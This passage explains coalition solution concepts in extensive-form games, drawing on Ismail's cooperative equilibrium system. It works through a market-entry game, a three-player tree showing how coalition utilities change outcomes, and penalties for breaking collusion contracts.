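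Secret payments can also align the members' interests, because other players can't base a punishment on who paid whom. In Ali and Liu's model of a labour market, a wide range of outcomes is possible if everyone can see past wages, but the possible payoffs shrink to the core of the one-period game if only the employer and the worker know the wage.

The market game isn't repeated, and only one firm moves at a time. A coalition that can't commit to later moves can therefore do no more there than its members can individually, and the same test selects the subgame-perfect equilibrium.

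| Concept | Can deviators commit to later moves? | Solution of the market game |
|---|---|---|
| Subgame-perfect strong Nash equilibrium | Yes | None |
| Subgame-perfect core | Yes, and they can share payoffs | Empty |
| Cooperative equilibrium system | Yes | 30, 40, 30, 0 |
| Coalitional maximin, one move at a time | Yes | 20, 0, 0, 100 |
| Perfect coalitional equilibrium, adapted to the tree | No | 30, 40, 30, 0 |

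### Computing cost and coalition utilities

Ismail acknowledges that a cooperative equilibrium system becomes much harder to compute as the number of players grows. If all coalitions are feasible and everyone else moves later, a first mover in a game with n players can join 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 coalitions, which is 7 in the market game and 511 with ten players. Each coalition creates a parallel game with its own subgames and parallel games. Even checking a proposed solution is laborious, because the solution has to specify what happens in all of these games. An online program exists for games with three players.

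The choice of coalition utility raises a different problem, since it can determine the result. Ismail has a three-player example in which each coalition maximises the smallest payoff among its members. This is one of his two versions:

```
Player 1
 ├─ L ─── Player 2
 │         ├─ a ─── Player 3
 │         │         ├─ e ── (5, 5, 3)
 │         │         └─ f ── (2, 2, 1)
 │         └─ b ─── Player 3
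 │                   ├─ g ── (4, 4, 5)
 │                   └─ h ── (1, 6, 4)
 └─ R ─── Player 2
           ├─ c ─── Player 3
           │         ├─ i ── (3, 4, 3)
           │         └─ j ── (2, 2, 6)
           └─ d ─── Player 3
                     ├─ k ── (1, 1, 6)
                     └─ l ── (6, 3, 5)
```

After L, players 2 and 3 would collude and choose (1, 6, 4), so player 1, acting alone, chooses R, which gives (2, 2, 6). If player 1 joins player 2, they reach (5, 5, 3), which both prefer to (2, 2, 6).

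Player 1 would like to join player 3 and reach (6, 3, 5). Player 3 would accept, since the alternative is now (5, 5, 3). But if the coalition maximises the smaller of its two payoffs, it would answer c with i, because payoffs of 3 and 3 have a higher minimum than 2 and 6. Player 2 would then choose c and get 4, instead of 3 from d. The coalition therefore can't reach (6, 3, 5), and the solution is (5, 5, 3).

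If coalitions instead maximise the sum of their members' payoffs, players 1 and 3 would answer c with j, which gives player 2 only 2. Player 2 would therefore choose d, and the solution would be (6, 3, 5). The tree and the individual payoffs are the same in both cases, so predicting the outcome requires knowing how players 1 and 3 would settle a disagreement that arises only if player 2 chooses c.

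Ismail leaves this choice to the modeler and notes that a coalition needs only a best option in the relevant parallel games, not a full utility function. This makes the theory more general but leaves open which option the partners would choose. The worst-case value avoids the problem by counting any joint deviation that benefits every member, though these may include deviations the coalition would never choose.

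### Enforcement

Players in Ismail's model can leave a coalition even after signing a contract, but leaving may be costly. A contract is binding if breaking it costs more than keeping it, and the utilities are supposed to include these costs.

In the market game, Firm 3 gains 20 by abandoning Firm 2 after the fight has begun. Firm 2 also gains 20 if it abandons Firm 1 and colludes with Firm 3. Suppose the penalty for leaving is the same for every coalition and firms can't pay each other. If the penalty is below 20, Firm 3 will abandon Firm 2, so Firm 1 can safely enter the small market without a partner. If it is above 20, the collusion between Firms 2 and 3 would hold, but so would an earlier agreement between Firms 1 and 2. Firm 1 gets 30 either way. The collusion threatens Firm 1 only if Firms 2 and 3 can enforce their agreement better than Firm 1 can enforce its own, perhaps because they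 are in the same country or deal with each other regularly.

A promised reward wouldn't easily replace a penalty. Firm 2 would have to offer Firm 3 more than 20 to keep fighting, but Firm 2 gains only 20 from the collusion. Firm 3 would also have to trust Firm 2 to pay after the fight, when Firm 2 no longer needs anything from it.
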